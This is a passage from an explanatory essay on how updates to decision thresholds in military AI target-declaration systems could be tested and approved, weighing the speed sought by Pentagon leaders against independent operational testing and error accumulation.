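The medical rule for a failed change also depends on the existing version still being acceptable. In theater A, rejecting a new threshold leaves the old one in use, with a selective error of 5%. A military plan therefore needs a fallback, such as withholding all declarations of obscured vehicles if the system can detect when a vehicle is obscured. Finally, the agency is separate from the companies it regulates, whereas the Pentagon approves the weapons it fields. A commander who wants a change and the official who reviews it may therefore report to the same secretary.

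### The dispute over speed

Retired Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has argued for testing AI closer to the fighting. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says he expects some updates to take "hours and days, not months and years". He warns that without regular updates, a system goes stale and the enemy corrupts it until it is worse than having no AI. He doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war", and he suggests training people in combat units to do the testing.

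Pentagon leaders made a similar case for adaptation in 2026. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command and said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". According to MeriTalk, the project that will set up the command is meant to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. A November 30 memo scheduled the command's initial capability for October 1, 2027, and made it part of the mission to "operationalize adaptation", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Neither account mentions thresholds or who would test a change, so it is unclear whether the decisions moving closer to units include threshold changes.

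Delay can do a lot of harm even by the standards of someone who cares only about avoiding errors. If theater A supplies 1,000 candidates a day, the old threshold produces 30 wrong declarations a day and the higher one produces 8. Waiting 30 days for permission to raise it would allow 660 avoidable wrong declarations. How many of those would lead to deaths depends on what people do with them. Shanahan and Hegseth do not estimate in these statements how many lives are lost to slow approvals.

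The Pentagon's operational testing office recommended operational testing before each substantive update to a system that can cause lethal effects or lead directly to them. The National Academies agree in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). They expect the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change, and suggest that a short test in a realistic simulation could be enough. Under that approach, a small threshold change within a tested range might need little or no new testing. Lowering the threshold in theater A to restore the old abstention rate would increase declarations by a third, which could well count as substantive.

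Results from simulation don't always hold in real use either. At the event where Shanahan spoke, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security described an experimental program that had beaten a human pilot in simulated dogfights. In a real aircraft, test pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel behavior that had impressed people in the simulator. A threshold that testers check only on simulated snow could likewise work poorly in real snow.

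Repeated local changes can also weaken the evidence behind a system. Kapusta and colleagues call for careful configuration control and periodic retesting, because systems that change after deployment may develop new faults. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad threshold will pass by luck. Suppose 20 units each test the same bad threshold, whose true selective error is at the 2% limit, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it. The chance that at least one unit passes it is 64%. If the other units hear only about that success and copy it, the bad threshold will spread with seemingly good evidence behind it. A central record of every attempt, including failures, would prevent this.

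The two sides partly agree. Shanahan also warns that rushing AI into the field to compete with China is risky, because some systems won't work as intended. The National Academies want people and computers in the field that can retrain and retest models, since forward units often lack the bandwidth to send all their data home. They also propose placing trained testers in operational units. The remaining dispute seems to be over how independent those testers must be from the commander who wants the change.

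Project Maven is one example of faster approval. According to the National Academies, its updates went through laboratory and flight tests, after which the Maven team and the users agreed on whether performance was adequate compared with existing methods. The Academies liked this flexibility but acknowledged that it could leave performance requirements too vague. An official from the operational testing office also told the Academies that the department lacked proven test designs for AI. That was in 2023, before the current testing manual, but it is a reason to be careful about handing the job to a unit without a detailed procedure.

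How much time approval in advance saves depends on how fast the evidence arrives. For 149 audited declarations in theater A, followed by a 30-day review, the times would be:

| Drones sharing data | Audit | Audit and review | With approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 days | 51 days | 21 days |
| 10 | 2 days | 32 days | 2 days |

This assumes that auditors can confirm what each vehicle is on the day the drone sees it. If that takes two months, even instant approval won't produce an update within the hours or days Shanahan mentions. Faster computing won't shorten that wait either. The National Academies report that one developer working on Maven cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, but that system used test data that people had already collected and labelled.

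Some changes will still fall outside the approved range and be too urgent for a full review. The Air Force has an emergency route for reprogramming electronic warfare equipment when threats change, and the National Academies suggest considering it as a model for urgent AI updates. A similar route for thresholds could let a named officer accept the risk of a lower threshold for a few days. Every new declaration would go to audit, and the stricter threshold would return automatically unless the results supported the change.
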